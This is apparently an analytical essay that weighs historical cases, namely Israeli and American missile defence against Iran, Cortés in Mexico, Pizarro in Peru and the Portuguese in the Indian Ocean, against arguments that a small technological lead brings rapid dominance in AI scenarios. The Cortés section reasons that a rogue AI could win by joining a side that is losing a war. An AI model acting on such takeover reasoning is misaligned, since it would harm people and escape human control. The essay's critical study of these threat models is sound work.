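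This record supports Aschenbrenner's view of what better technology can do. Two years after the first attack, and after Iran had made several changes to its methods, the defenders still stopped most of the ballistic missiles and nearly all the drones. The 650 missiles Iran fired in 2026 killed 20 civilians and foreign nationals in Israel, fewer than died in the 12 days of June 2025. But the advantage took a long time to build. Israel put the Arrow 2 interceptor into service in 2000 and Arrow 3 in 2017.

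Iran also did serious harm elsewhere despite a high interception rate. It fired drones and missiles at refineries and tankers around the Persian Gulf and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Armstrong judged in spring 2026 that Iran's missiles and drones had been "strategically successful" even though Iran had suffered many tactical losses.

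### Running out of interceptors

The defenders used interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. In June 2025, American forces fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, perhaps slightly more, and about 80 SM-3s, which are ship-launched missiles that hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Researchers writing for Arms Control Wonk checked part of this using a Jordanian photographer's videos, which covered only parts of the war. They confirmed at least 39 THAAD and 34 Arrow 3 launches.

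Estimates of the share of the American THAAD stock used in those 12 days range from 14%, in JINSA's *US Used 14% of its THAAD Stockpile Against Iran, a Report Says*, to about a quarter. ynet's *US used 25% of its THAAD interceptors to defend Israel against Iran* says the United States produced 11 in 2024 and expected 12 in 2025. These are probably orders, because CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, a study of Pentagon delivery schedules, found that American forces had received none since July 2023 and would get no more until April 2027. The factory was still producing interceptors, but apparently for foreign buyers. Whether measured by orders or deliveries, the United States had fired many years' worth in less than two weeks. The SM-3s fired amounted to about two years of deliveries at the 2025 rate of 39 a year.

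The war of 2026 used up more interceptors. American forces fired over 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 ship-launched ones to defend Israel, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows, so its defence depended on an ally's stockpile at least as much as on its own. CSIS estimated that by July the United States had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors left, down from 452 before the war, and about a third of its Patriots, which engage missiles at lower altitude (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) gives a much higher upper limit for the number used. The true size of the stock is secret, so neither estimate is certain.

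Money alone cannot quickly end the interceptor shortage. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that THAAD and Patriot stocks will take three years or more to recover. In September 2026, the chairman of Arrow's manufacturer said its production lines were running around the clock but supplies were still under constant pressure (Eichner 2026, *‘I’ll never sleep soundly’*). Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove such production limits, but in 2026 they were already affecting decisions. Israel began conserving its Arrows in March and relied more on David's Sling, a cheaper system for lower altitudes. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy 2026) links a pause in the American campaign in late July to the shortage.

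Israel is trying to improve its missile defences. It has upgraded David's Sling to perform better against ballistic missiles, after the system missed those that hit the towns of Arad and Dimona in March, according to Ben Kimon (2026), who cites Bloomberg. On December 2, 2026, Israel announced the first successful flight test of Arrow 4, which it is developing with the United States to intercept fast Iranian warheads that manoeuvre as they descend. Newdick (2026), in *Israel’s Arrow 4 Next-Generation Missile Defense Interceptor Has Been Tested*, dates the programme's announcement to 2021 and notes that Israel did not say whether the test included an interception. The programme has taken five years to reach this stage, despite an urgent need and an experienced manufacturer.

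### What attacking first achieved

The most effective way to save interceptors was to destroy missiles and launchers before Iran could use them. In 2026, Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles across the region on the first day, but fewer than 30 a day, on average, in the second week. Some of that drop may have been deliberate rationing, but strikes on launchers had also kept Iran's salvos small in June 2025. Without those strikes, the interceptors would have run out sooner and Iran could have repeated the concentrated attack of October 2024. Israel and the United States could carry out the strikes only because Iran's air defences were so weak. In June 2025, those defences achieved little beyond shooting down an Israeli drone. Iran's failure to stop these strikes resembles the Gulf War more closely than the interception rate does, and is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument.

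The effect wore off within months. Eight months after the 12-day war, Iran had enough missiles to fire more than 2,000. On April 8, 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Iranians "can no longer build missiles", and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that more than 80% of their missile facilities were gone. But Iran fired nearly 30 ballistic missiles at Israel in early June, according to OPB's *Israel and Iran exchange missile fire threatening Middle East truce* (2026), and fired more at American forces in July. Cregor (2026) reports in *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal* that by November Iran had at least 1,700 left and was building about 50 a month. At that rate it would add 600 in a year, while the United States had planned to order 37 THAAD interceptors for 2026.

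To keep the benefit of attacking first, Israel and the United States would therefore have to attack again every year or so, before their own stocks had recovered. The method would also be much harder to use against a stronger opponent. China has about 500 missiles that can reach the American bases on Guam, with 250 mobile launchers to fire them, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute considers a similar campaign against them infeasible. The institute also expects North Korea to learn from Iran's losses that it should move its missiles out of their tunnels early in a crisis and fire first.

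## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The force that conquered Mexico seems to have been tiny, unlike the forces that fought Iran. According to Kokotajlo's post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Cortés had about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons when he landed in April 1519.

The figure of 500 Spaniards is about right for Cortés's landing in 1519. Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* follows the soldier and chronicler Bernal Díaz in giving 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. But the army that took the Aztec capital in August 1521 had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous troops. The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood".

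| Date | Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | Landing on the Gulf coast | About 500 soldiers and 100 sailors | None |
| September 1519 | War with Tlaxcala | About 300, falling to 250 | Fewer than 100 warriors, plus porters |
| November 1519 | Entry into Tenochtitlan | 250–500 | Hundreds or several thousand |
| June 1520 | Flight from Tenochtitlan | 1,000–2,000, of whom 400–1,200 died | Thousands, of whom at least 1,000 died |
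| December 1520 | Return to the Valley of Mexico | About 580 | Tlaxcalan troops, number uncertain |
| May–August 1521 | Siege of Tenochtitlan | About 900 at the start | 50,000–200,000 |

Most of these figures go back to conquistadors who hoped for land and money from the Spanish crown, so they are approximate.

### War and alliance with Tlaxcala

The Mexica, the people of the island city of Tenochtitlan, led the alliance of three cities that historians call the Aztec empire. They usually left conquered rulers in place and collected tribute from them. A few hostile states remained independent, notably Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces east of the capital. By 1519 Tlaxcala had been fighting the empire for nearly six decades and was losing.

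Cortés marched inland in August 1519. When his horsemen chased a small party of Tlaxcalans, about 3,000 warriors ambushed his force. More attacks followed, including one at night, when the Spaniards could not see to aim. About 50 of the 300 Spaniards died, and most of the others were wounded. HistoryNet estimates that the expedition's porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to 12 hours of hard fighting. Hassig's *Xicotencatl*, a study of the general who led the attacks, argues that the Spaniards would have lost if the war had continued.

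Tlaxcala's rulers ended the fighting instead. Their losses were heavy, the Aztec empire had almost surrounded them, and one of the four rulers, Maxixcatl, stood to gain if the general failed. They had also seen what Spanish weapons could do. Armies in central Mexico tried to break through the enemy's line and attack its exposed flanks, which was very difficult when both sides had the same weapons. The Spaniards could open a gap but had too few men to exploit it, while Tlaxcala had enough.

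Here Cortés showed little of the cunning that Kokotajlo attributes to the conquistadors. He had misjudged the Tlaxcalans, his men were close to mutiny, and his peace offers had failed. He survived because the Tlaxcalans themselves decided to stop fighting.

### Into Tenochtitlan and out again

The Spaniards and their new allies went first to Cholula, where they massacred the city's nobles. Cortés's men later claimed they had discovered a plot. Hassig doubts this and points out that Cholula had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the empire, so the Tlaxcalans had good reason to want the attack. The attack removed an enemy a day's march from their border and tested whether the Spaniards would fight for them.

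Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on November 8, 1519. The Mexica ruler Moctezuma had kept watch on the coast since 1517 and sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and ships. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) thinks he avoided battle because he knew the Spaniards won in open country. Heavy losses just outside his capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt. Townsend finds little evidence that anyone at the time seriously believed the Spaniards were gods, which is the reason a popular version of the story gives for Moctezuma letting Cortés in.

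Townsend disputes Cortés's claim to the Spanish king that he arrested Moctezuma within about a week and then ruled the empire through him for months. If true, the claim would be the episode's best evidence for rapid dominance by a small force. The king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or fell in a just war, so Cortés needed to report an early submission followed by a rebellion. His account is also inconsistent, describing Moctezuma sometimes as a prisoner and sometimes as in control. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés. Until then the Spaniards were probably guests who depended on their hosts for food.

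Cortés went to the coast, defeated Narváez and took over hundreds of his men. While he was away, his deputy massacred people celebrating a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés came back with more Spaniards than he had ever commanded, but they could not hold out. On the night of June 30, 1520, they fled along a causeway across the lake, where they had no room to form ranks or use their horses. Townsend puts the Spanish dead at 400 to 600. Hassig counts more than 865 dead by the time the survivors reached Tlaxcala.

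### The return and the siege

The survivors could not have withstood another attack by Tlaxcala. The general Xicotencatl argued against continuing the alliance, but the rulers renewed it on better terms for Tlaxcala, including lordship over Cholula and two other cities. Seven ships with men and supplies reached the coast in mid-1520, and three more came early in 1521. Cortés built forts along the road to the sea to keep this supply line open.

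Cortés returned to the Valley of Mexico in late December. A faction in Texcoco, one of the empire's three leading cities, joined him and gave him a base beside the lake. Tlaxcalan workers, directed by a Spanish shipwright, had meanwhile cut and shaped the timber for 13 brigantines, small warships with sails and oars.

The siege began in late May 1521. The brigantines sank canoes and helped cut off the island while troops advanced along the causeways. The troops filled gaps the defenders had cut in the causeways and levelled houses so horses could operate in the city. On June 30 the Mexica won a major battle and captured between 40 and 68 Spaniards. Many of Cortés's allies left, but most later returned. The city fell on August 13, about 28 months after the landing.

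### Steel, horses, guns and ships

In open country, a few hundred Spaniards could defeat much larger armies. In the campaign that followed the flight, Cortés recorded no deaths in his company until several weeks and many battles had passed.

Restall, a leading historian of the conquest, gives most of the credit to the steel sword, according to *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education. A passage on the blog Far Outliers (2012) explains that steel was less brittle than the obsidian, or volcanic glass, that edged Mexican weapons, and that Spanish swords were longer. A swordsman could fight for hours and kill many opponents while suffering only light wounds. The passage cites the military historian John Guilmartin in support, although he cautioned that no single factor explained Spanish success in combat. Obsidian takes a sharper edge than steel, so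 the advantage was smaller than it sounds. Tlaxcalan warriors reportedly beheaded two horses in one battle, each with a single blow.

Spanish crossbows took about a minute to reload and harquebuses, an early type of musket, about a minute and a half, while Tlaxcalan archers and dart-throwers could manage about six shots a minute. But the bolts and bullets went through quilted cotton armour and broke up attacking lines before most Mexican weapons were close enough to do much damage.

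Daniel considers cavalry the decisive arm. Cavalry had lost much of its importance in Europe because infantry had learned to stop horsemen with dense ranks of long pikes. Mexican armies probably fought in looser lines, with about six feet between swordsmen, because each man needed room to swing his weapon. About a week after the flight from Tenochtitlan, a large Mexica army caught the exhausted survivors on open ground at Otumba. The Spanish infantry stood close together while horsemen in groups of five repeatedly charged through the enemy and killed the commanders. The Mexica army fled.

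As in the Gulf War, the weapons were most effective against an army whose way of fighting left it vulnerable to them. Cortés's horsemen had been nearly useless on the causeway a week earlier.

The brigantines gave Cortés control of the lake, but Townsend thinks the ocean-going ships mattered more than any weapon, because they could bring reinforcements indefinitely. The ships also carried information. In July 1520, a year before the city fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer saw Aztec treasures on display in Brussels, while the Mexica still had no settled name for the Spaniards.

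### How the Mexica adapted

The Mexica changed their methods quickly. They made extra-long spears to reach horsemen and dug pits for the horses to fall into. At Xochimilco, on a lake south of the capital, warriors with improvised pikes stopped a cavalry charge and dragged Cortés from his horse, but his men rescued him. Canoe crews learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them. Defenders drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the brigantines, and once lured two into shallow water and captured them. They also opened a dike to try to trap the attackers on an island.

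Captured weapons helped the Mexica less. They used Spanish lances at once, but crossbows took skill. They seem to have made captured crossbowmen shoot at the Spaniards or teach the Mexica to shoot, and the bolts missed. Guns were useless without powder, so when the Mexica captured a cannon they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it.

Most of these countermeasures worked only if the Spaniards came to a particular place, such as a pit or a narrow street. Fighting in close ranks with pikes, as Europeans did, would have been a more general defense against cavalry. Daniel, citing Hassig, explains that the Mexica would have had to retrain their professional warriors, and that dense ranks would also have been a better target for guns. The Mexica had less than 14 months between driving the Spaniards out and losing the city, and an epidemic took up part of that time.

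Moctezuma had also offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that refused to join the Spaniards. But Cortés was a more immediate threat to the towns, and he burned several that received Mexica envoys.

### Whose victory it was

Indigenous allies supplied most of the soldiers, as well as food, porters, guides, labour for the ships and a refuge after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan. Without these allies, Cortés could not have besieged the city, which had perhaps a quarter of a million people. Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that the conquest was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. HistoryNet goes further and calls it a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took the credit.

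Recent historians largely accept that these alliances were important. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight books on the period and calls the old question of how a few Spaniards defeated great empires misleading. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, presents the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the region's peoples. In an afterword to the 2021 edition of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall regrets having used the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves.

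Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without allies, but she thinks they kept those allies because of their technology. Indigenous rulers saw that they could not protect their towns from mounted raids, and that more ships kept arriving. Many allies left after the Mexica victory of June 30, 1521. The usual explanation for their return is that the great victory Mexica priests had promised within eight days did not come. Townsend notes that in Cortés's account the allies came back just after a ship had delivered powder and crossbows.

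Townsend's evidence that allies joined out of fear comes largely from Cortés's letters, the same source she distrusts on Moctezuma's arrest. Cortés had an interest in describing allies as frightened subjects of his king. Fear also does not explain why Tlaxcala kept the alliance in July 1520, when the Spaniards had just lost more than half their men and the Tlaxcalans could easily have killed the rest. They kept it because they still wanted to defeat the Mexica. Fear better explains why some cities, such as Xochimilco, joined late in the war.

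She also argues that a European victory was inevitable, whether by Cortés or by some later expedition. Her claim is about a continent that could keep sending ships, so it does not imply that 500 men would win in two years.

### What smallpox did

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with Narváez's expedition, and by autumn it was spreading through Tenochtitlan. Nobody in the region had immunity, while most Spaniards had survived the disease as children. It killed Cuitlahuac, who had succeeded Moctezuma a few months earlier.

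Estimates of the epidemic's death toll vary widely. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* puts it at 40% of Mexico's population within a year. The Franciscan missionary Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, wrote that more than half the people died in most provinces, and modern estimates often fall between a quarter and a half. The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the epidemic was much milder and that accounts of catastrophe rest on a few unreliable sources. Nobody counted the dead at the time. Estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest range from about 5 million to 25 million, so even an agreed percentage would leave the number of deaths very uncertain.

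The Mexica had expelled the Spaniards from Tenochtitlan before smallpox took hold there, and the epidemic then struck the city while Cortés was rebuilding his army. But it also killed his allies, including Maxixcatl, his main supporter in Tlaxcala, whose heir was a boy of 12 or 13. Townsend therefore doubts that disease decided the war, but her argument is only partly convincing. If smallpox killed the same share of Mexica and Tlaxcalans, it left the balance between them unchanged but made the few hundred Spaniards, who rarely caught it, more important to both. It also disrupted the city's command as it prepared for a siege. The epidemic almost certainly helped Cortés, but there is no good way to tell whether he would have won without it.

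### Joining a war already under way

The Spaniards' record best shows what their technology could do without allies. In September 1519 they fought Tlaxcala with steel, horses, crossbows and guns, and with fewer than 100 indigenous warriors on their side. Within weeks they were close to destruction. In 1521 they had three times as many Spaniards, the same kinds of weapons, a fleet on the lake and a huge allied army, and they still needed almost three months to take Tenochtitlan.

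This was despite a technological lead far greater than any in the AI scenarios. Townsend, drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, traces that lead to farming, which began thousands of years earlier in Eurasia and so gave people there more time to develop metalworking, ships and other technologies. The Mexica had no iron or horses, and they could not have matched Spanish technology in decades, let alone in one to three years. The conquest is therefore weak evidence that a technological lead alone brings quick dominance.

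The conquest of Mexico is much better evidence that a small group of outsiders with unfamiliar abilities can win by joining an existing conflict. The Spaniards were valuable to Tlaxcala because they could reliably break an enemy line, which Tlaxcala's large army could not do. Kokotajlo and colleagues draw this lesson in *AI 2027*. On the Mexican evidence, a rogue AI would need a side that was losing, or feared losing, and that valued its help enough to accept the risk, but it would not need to be stronger than everyone else.

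Cortés also needed luck. Weapons and Warfare quotes Hassig's view that the conquest had many plausible turning points. If Tlaxcala had kept fighting in 1519 or changed sides in 1520, Cortés's expedition would have failed, as many others did, and would not be cited as a precedent.

The Tlaxcalans were used to empires that took tribute and left local rulers alone. They expected their victory to bring them power in the region, but Spain wanted direct control. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, and its warriors helped Spain conquer other peoples from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

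## Pizarro in Peru, 1532 to 1572

Cortés needed more than two years to take the Aztec capital, but Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of a larger empire in one afternoon. The Inca state stretched about 4,000 kilometres along the Andes. It had a population of 10 million, according to *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* (Wiener, 2019), an interview with the writer of a popular history.

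In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that about 300 Spaniards conquered the Inca Empire, and that better technology and greater cunning gave them "an utterly decisive advantage". Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he captured the Inca ruler. Of these, 62 rode horses, and the force had four cannons and about a dozen harquebuses. But he had 300 to 500 men when he marched on the capital, Cusco, the following year, and Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the eventual total at more than 1,000.

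### The ambush at Cajamarca

Pizarro reached the highland town of Cajamarca on November 15, 1532. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, was camped across the valley with an army that the Spaniards estimated at 40,000 to 80,000. Pizarro sent about 20 horsemen to invite him into town, a trick that European raiders in the Americas had used for decades to seize local rulers.

Atahualpa came the next afternoon, carried on a litter, with up to 6,000 guards and attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards were hiding in the buildings around the main square. After a short ceremony in which they called on him to submit to their king and religion, they fired their cannons and their horsemen charged into the crowd. The square had few exits, so Atahualpa's people could not spread out or escape. The Spaniards pulled him from his litter alive and killed between 2,000 and 6,000 of his followers,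 while one slave died on the Spanish side.

Steel and horses made the killing possible, but they don't explain why Atahualpa walked into the trap. He had let the Spaniards through mountain passes where his army could have stopped them. He knew how few they were, and he had just won a war against forces far larger than theirs. According to Spanish accounts, he later said he had meant to capture them himself and keep their horses.

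Atahualpa's army did not attack after the ambush because he was still giving orders, and he told his generals to hold back. He had gold and silver brought from across the empire to buy his freedom. One of his best generals, Chalcuchima, came to Cajamarca and became a prisoner too. Osprey Publishing's *Cuzco 1536–37* credits Pizarro with understanding that whoever seized the autocrat would control the state. For eight months this was largely true of the part of the state that obeyed Atahualpa. The Spaniards used the time to collect the ransom and wait for reinforcements, then executed him on July 26, 1533.

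### An empire divided by civil war

Much of the empire did not want Atahualpa back. His father, Huayna Capac, had died in the mid-1520s, probably in an epidemic that also killed the chosen heir. Many historians think it was smallpox, which would have reached the Andes ahead of the Spaniards. Atahualpa, based in the north, then fought his brother Huascar, based in Cusco, for the succession. Atahualpa's generals captured Huascar and occupied Cusco only months before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa, by then a prisoner of the Spaniards, had Huascar killed.

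In Peru, whom the epidemic killed therefore mattered at least as much as how many it killed. It left two claimants, whose war forced every province to choose a side. The Cañari, a northern people, had chosen Huascar, and Atahualpa punished them brutally for it. They sent a delegation to the coast to meet the Spaniards. Pizarro had seen the town of Tumbes thriving on his first visit to that coast four years earlier, and found the town in ruins when he returned.

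The civil war also gave Pizarro replacement rulers. He crowned Tupac Huallpa, another of Huayna Capac's sons, who died while travelling with him to Cusco. Another brother, Manco Inca, then joined the Spaniards and escorted them into the capital in November 1533, where Huascar's supporters saw Pizarro as the man who had removed their enemy.

### The march to Cusco

The eyewitness accounts describe the march of 1533 as a steady advance by a few hundred Spaniards. In *Re-Visualizing History*, Mikecz (2026) tries to map what those accounts omit and argues that the march was closer to an escorted journey. Pizarro lost only five or six Spaniards in three months of travel through some of the steepest country in the world, all in one battle at Vilcaconga, near Cusco. Andean communities fed the column along the road, and Inca nobles scouted hundreds of kilometres ahead of it.

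Mikecz estimates that more than 10,000 Andeans, Central Americans and Africans travelled with the Spaniards as soldiers, porters, cooks, servants and slaves. No witness counted them, so the estimate rests on indirect evidence. The Spaniards recorded leaving Cajamarca with at least 17,000 kilograms of gold and silver, which alone would have taken about 1,000 porters to carry. The Wanka, a people of the central highlands, later said that they had supplied several thousand porters. They said this around 1560, when they hoped for rewards from the Spanish crown, and may have exaggerated. Even if they did, the treasure still required porters, and the newly crowned emperor who travelled with the Spaniards is unlikely to have gone without an army and a court.

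Resistance was stronger in the north, where Atahualpa's remaining generals kept fighting. In 1534 Manco helped the Spaniards drive one of them, Quizquiz, back towards Quito. By 1535 the Spaniards held the empire's main cities and had founded Lima on the coast.

### The siege of Cusco

Manco turned against his Spanish allies in 1536, after those in Cusco had robbed, imprisoned and humiliated him. He assembled his army without their noticing. HistoryNet puts it at 100,000 to 200,000 men, which is probably too high, since the Spaniards who made such estimates liked to stress how badly outnumbered they were. There were 196 Spaniards in Cusco, 86 of them with horses. HistoryNet says they had about 500 indigenous allies, while Mikecz writes of thousands.

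Manco had fought beside the Spaniards and knew what their cavalry could do. When his troops first appeared on the hills around the city, 70 of the horsemen were away looking for him. An attack then would probably have succeeded, but the horsemen returned before one came. His high priest urged him to attack at once, but he waited weeks for every contingent to arrive. His men attacked on May 6. They wrapped red-hot stones in cotton and slung them onto the thatched roofs, and most of Cusco burned. The Spaniards took refuge in two large stone buildings on the main square. The roof of one caught fire, and African slaves stationed on top apparently put it out.

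The attackers tried to make the horses useless. They barricaded the streets, dug pits in the farming terraces and broke open aqueducts to turn the fields around the city into marsh. They also tangled the horses' legs with bolas, stones tied to cords that Andean hunters threw at deer. In one narrow street they pushed a wall over onto a group of riders. Indigenous auxiliaries fought their way in and pulled the stunned Spaniards out.

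These measures confined the Spaniards but did not drive them out. Manco's men held Sacsayhuamán, a hilltop fortress overlooking the city. The Spaniards and their auxiliaries climbed its walls with ladders at night, when Inca armies rarely fought, and took it after the defenders ran short of water, stones and arrows. HistoryNet estimates that the uprising had by then killed 2,000 to 4,000 Inca and about 35 Spaniards. The siege lasted until early 1537. Most of Manco's soldiers were farmers, and he could not keep them from their fields indefinitely.

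### The relief columns

Manco's forces did much better in the mountains. Pizarro, who was in Lima, sent five expeditions to rescue the garrison in Cusco. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui wiped out four of them and chased the fifth back to the coast. His men trapped the columns in ravines and on narrow paths, where horses could not charge, and rolled boulders down on them.

Military historians have often described the Incas as slow to find a way to counter cavalry. John Hemming, who wrote a standard history of the conquest in 1970, credited the Inca victories over Spanish relief columns in 1536 to terrain that cancelled out the Spaniards' advantage in horses and weapons. Mikecz objects that the Incas caught some of these columns on the same roads that Pizarro had marched along easily in 1533. In his view, the people living along the roads had changed sides. Pizarro had guides, food and news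 of what lay ahead, but the relief columns did not know what they would meet.

The mountains must still have mattered, because Quizo could not repeat his success on the flat ground at Lima, where the Spaniards could use their cavalry. He died in the assault during his siege of the city. But steep country had not stopped the Spaniards in 1533, when local people were helping them. Their technological lead was the same in both years, and it was enough only when they had local help.

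The Incas also learned to use what they captured. One of the commanders at Sacsayhuamán fought with a Spanish shield and breastplate. In January 1537, a little over four years after Cajamarca, a Spanish force with many auxiliaries attacked Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo, in a valley northwest of Cusco. Manco's men flooded the plain below the town and drove the attackers off. Spanish accounts describe Manco directing the battle from a captured horse, lance in hand, and some add that Spanish prisoners prepared gunpowder for him. But a few horses and guns did not give him a cavalry or an arms industry, and the Spaniards could bring more horses and guns by sea.

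### Vilcabamba

Manco gave up the siege in 1537, when a Spanish army returned from an expedition to Chile. His brother Paullu sided with the Spaniards and brought his own followers. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains northwest of Cusco, and set up an independent Inca state. According to Mikecz, he still had more than 20,000 soldiers, who came out of the forest to raid Spanish settlements and the Andean communities allied with them.

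The state survived partly because the Spaniards were fighting each other. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's former partner, led the army from Chile and seized Cusco for himself. Pizarro's brothers executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's faction murdered Pizarro in 1541. Some of its members took refuge with Manco, then murdered him in about 1544, apparently hoping for a pardon.

Manco's sons ruled after him, and the conflict became more diplomatic than military. Sayri Tupac left Vilcabamba and swore obedience to the king. His brother Titu Cusi signed a treaty with the Spaniards in 1566 and accepted baptism. In 1570 Titu Cusi put his case to the king through the departing Spanish governor, in an account of the conquest titled *Instruccion del inca don Diego de Castro Titu Cusi Yupanqui*. It opens by calling his father and grandfather the natural lords of Peru, but in it he also uses a Christian name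 borrowed from the governor and asks for the governor's help. Titu Cusi died the next year. A new viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, invaded Vilcabamba in 1572, captured the last ruler, Tupac Amaru, and had him beheaded in Cusco.

### How rapid the conquest was

The conquest can look very fast or very slow, depending on which event marks its end.

| What the Spaniards had achieved | Date | Time since the ambush |
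|---|---|---|
| Captured the ruler and paralysed his government | November 1532 | Hours |
| Entered the capital | November 1533 | 1 year |
| Held the main cities, including Quito | 1534–1535 | 2–3 years |
| Outlasted the siege of Cusco | Early 1537 | More than 4 years |
| Ended organised Inca resistance | 1572 | Almost 40 years |

Short retellings usually end with the capture of Cusco. Wiener mentions both its capture within a year and the 36-year guerrilla war that followed Manco's uprising. The Spaniards took four to five years to gain a secure hold on most of Peru. They still came close to losing everything in 1536, but after 1537 the Incas in Vilcabamba could only raid the roads, not expel them. This estimate excludes the eight years Pizarro spent exploring the coast and raising men and money before Cajamarca.

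The relevant date depends on the claim about AI. Aschenbrenner cites Pizarro in a passage about overthrowing a government, so the relevant event there is the afternoon at Cajamarca. It is also the best historical match for the weapons he expects from a lead of only months, such as small drone swarms that threaten an opponent's leaders. But dominating another great power requires being able to stop it from fighting back, which the Spaniards could not do in 1533. World History Encyclopedia's *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* compares the empire at that stage to a house of cards that had not yet fully collapsed.

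### Whether the first blow decided the war

Those who cite Peru can reply that the ambush decided the outcome even though the fighting went on. After Cajamarca, the Incas never again had a ruler whom the whole empire accepted. The months of paralysis brought the Spaniards reinforcements, treasure that attracted more men, and a choice of allies. By the time Manco rebelled, they had a port, several towns, and supporters in many provinces, including Manco's brother. Manco lost even though he adapted well. On this reading, an attacker doesn't need to control a country quickly if the first blow leaves the defender permanently behind.

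This is a strong argument, and the course of the war largely supports it, but it depends on how the Inca state worked. Capturing Atahualpa was more useful than killing him would have been, because his generals kept obeying him in captivity. Cortés had less success holding Moctezuma captive, as the Mexica chose a new ruler and drove the Spaniards out of the city. In southern Chile, the Mapuche had no single ruler to capture, and much of their territory stayed independent until the 19th century. A modern government normally has a line of succession and would not take orders from a captured president. Nuclear powers have also planned for the loss of their leaders, since an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing a few people would have a strong reason to try.

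The ambush also depended on Atahualpa not knowing what the Spaniards could do. As far as anyone can tell, he had never heard of Cortés or Moctezuma, although Tenochtitlan had fallen 11 years earlier. This supports Kokotajlo's guess that the conquistadors' experience mattered as well as their equipment. But within four years, the Incas had learned enough for Manco to assemble an army in secret and for Quizo to destroy one Spanish column after another. In the AI scenarios, the rival is building the same technology a few months behind the leader and watching it closely, so the rival's government would expect this kind of attack.

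## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, 1505 to 1515

Critics of Kokotajlo's post attributed the conquests by Cortés and Pizarro mainly to disease. Smallpox did help Cortés, and an epidemic probably set off the civil war that helped Pizarro. In his answer, Kokotajlo relied heavily on his third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed the Portuguese in Asia from 1509 to 1515. Albuquerque captured some of the richest ports in the Indian Ocean with about a thousand men at a time, and the people he fought had long lived with the diseases that devastated the Americas.

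### The exchange over disease

Matthew Barnett, one of two critics Kokotajlo names in the AI Impacts post, argued that epidemics had wrecked the American empires before the Spaniards conquered them. He offered Africa as a test, since Africans had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little of the continent before the late 19th century. But Africa's resistance could also have other explanations, since many African armies had iron weapons and cavalry, which the Incas lacked, and malaria killed Europeans who went inland.

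Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without an epidemic, and that even if disease had cut the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls much further than its population. He thought Albuquerque's case was too different from the American conquests to help, because it involved trading ports rather than civilizations. Kokotajlo pointed out that one of the ports, Malacca, was itself a state, with many more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. But he conceded that if disease did explain the American conquests, Albuquerque's success could plausibly be attributed to luck or genius.

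Kokotajlo was right that disease cannot explain the Portuguese victories. Barnett's remark about ports is a more serious objection because it concerns what the Portuguese actually won.

### From Diu to Hormuz

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498. In 1505, King Manuel of Portugal sent out a viceroy, Francisco de Almeida, with about 20 ships and a long list of orders. A passage from Roger Crowley's history *Conquerors*, quoted on the site Far Outliers (2025), describes how well Manuel understood the choke points of the Indian Ocean, which he never saw. The main ones were the entrances to the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, and the strait at Malacca, which led to China.

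Egypt's Mamluk rulers, who taxed the spices that passed through the Red Sea, sent a fleet to drive the Portuguese out. Almeida destroyed it off Diu, in northwest India, in February 1509. Diu's governor was supposed to be Egypt's ally, but he had been negotiating with both sides and gave the fleet little help. Albuquerque took over from Almeida later that year.

| Place and date | Portuguese force | Local help | Result |
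|---|---|---|---|
| Diu, February 1509 | 18 ships, 800–1,500 men | About 400 Indian soldiers | Destroyed the Egyptian fleet |
| Goa, November 1510 | About 34 ships, 1,500–1,700 men | Indian soldiers and a corsair's fleet | Took the city |
| Malacca, July–August 1511 | 16–18 ships, 700–900 men | 200–300 Indian soldiers, boats from Chinese merchants | Took the city |
| Aden, March 1513 | About 20 ships, 1,000–1,700 men | 400–1,000 Indian soldiers | Failed |
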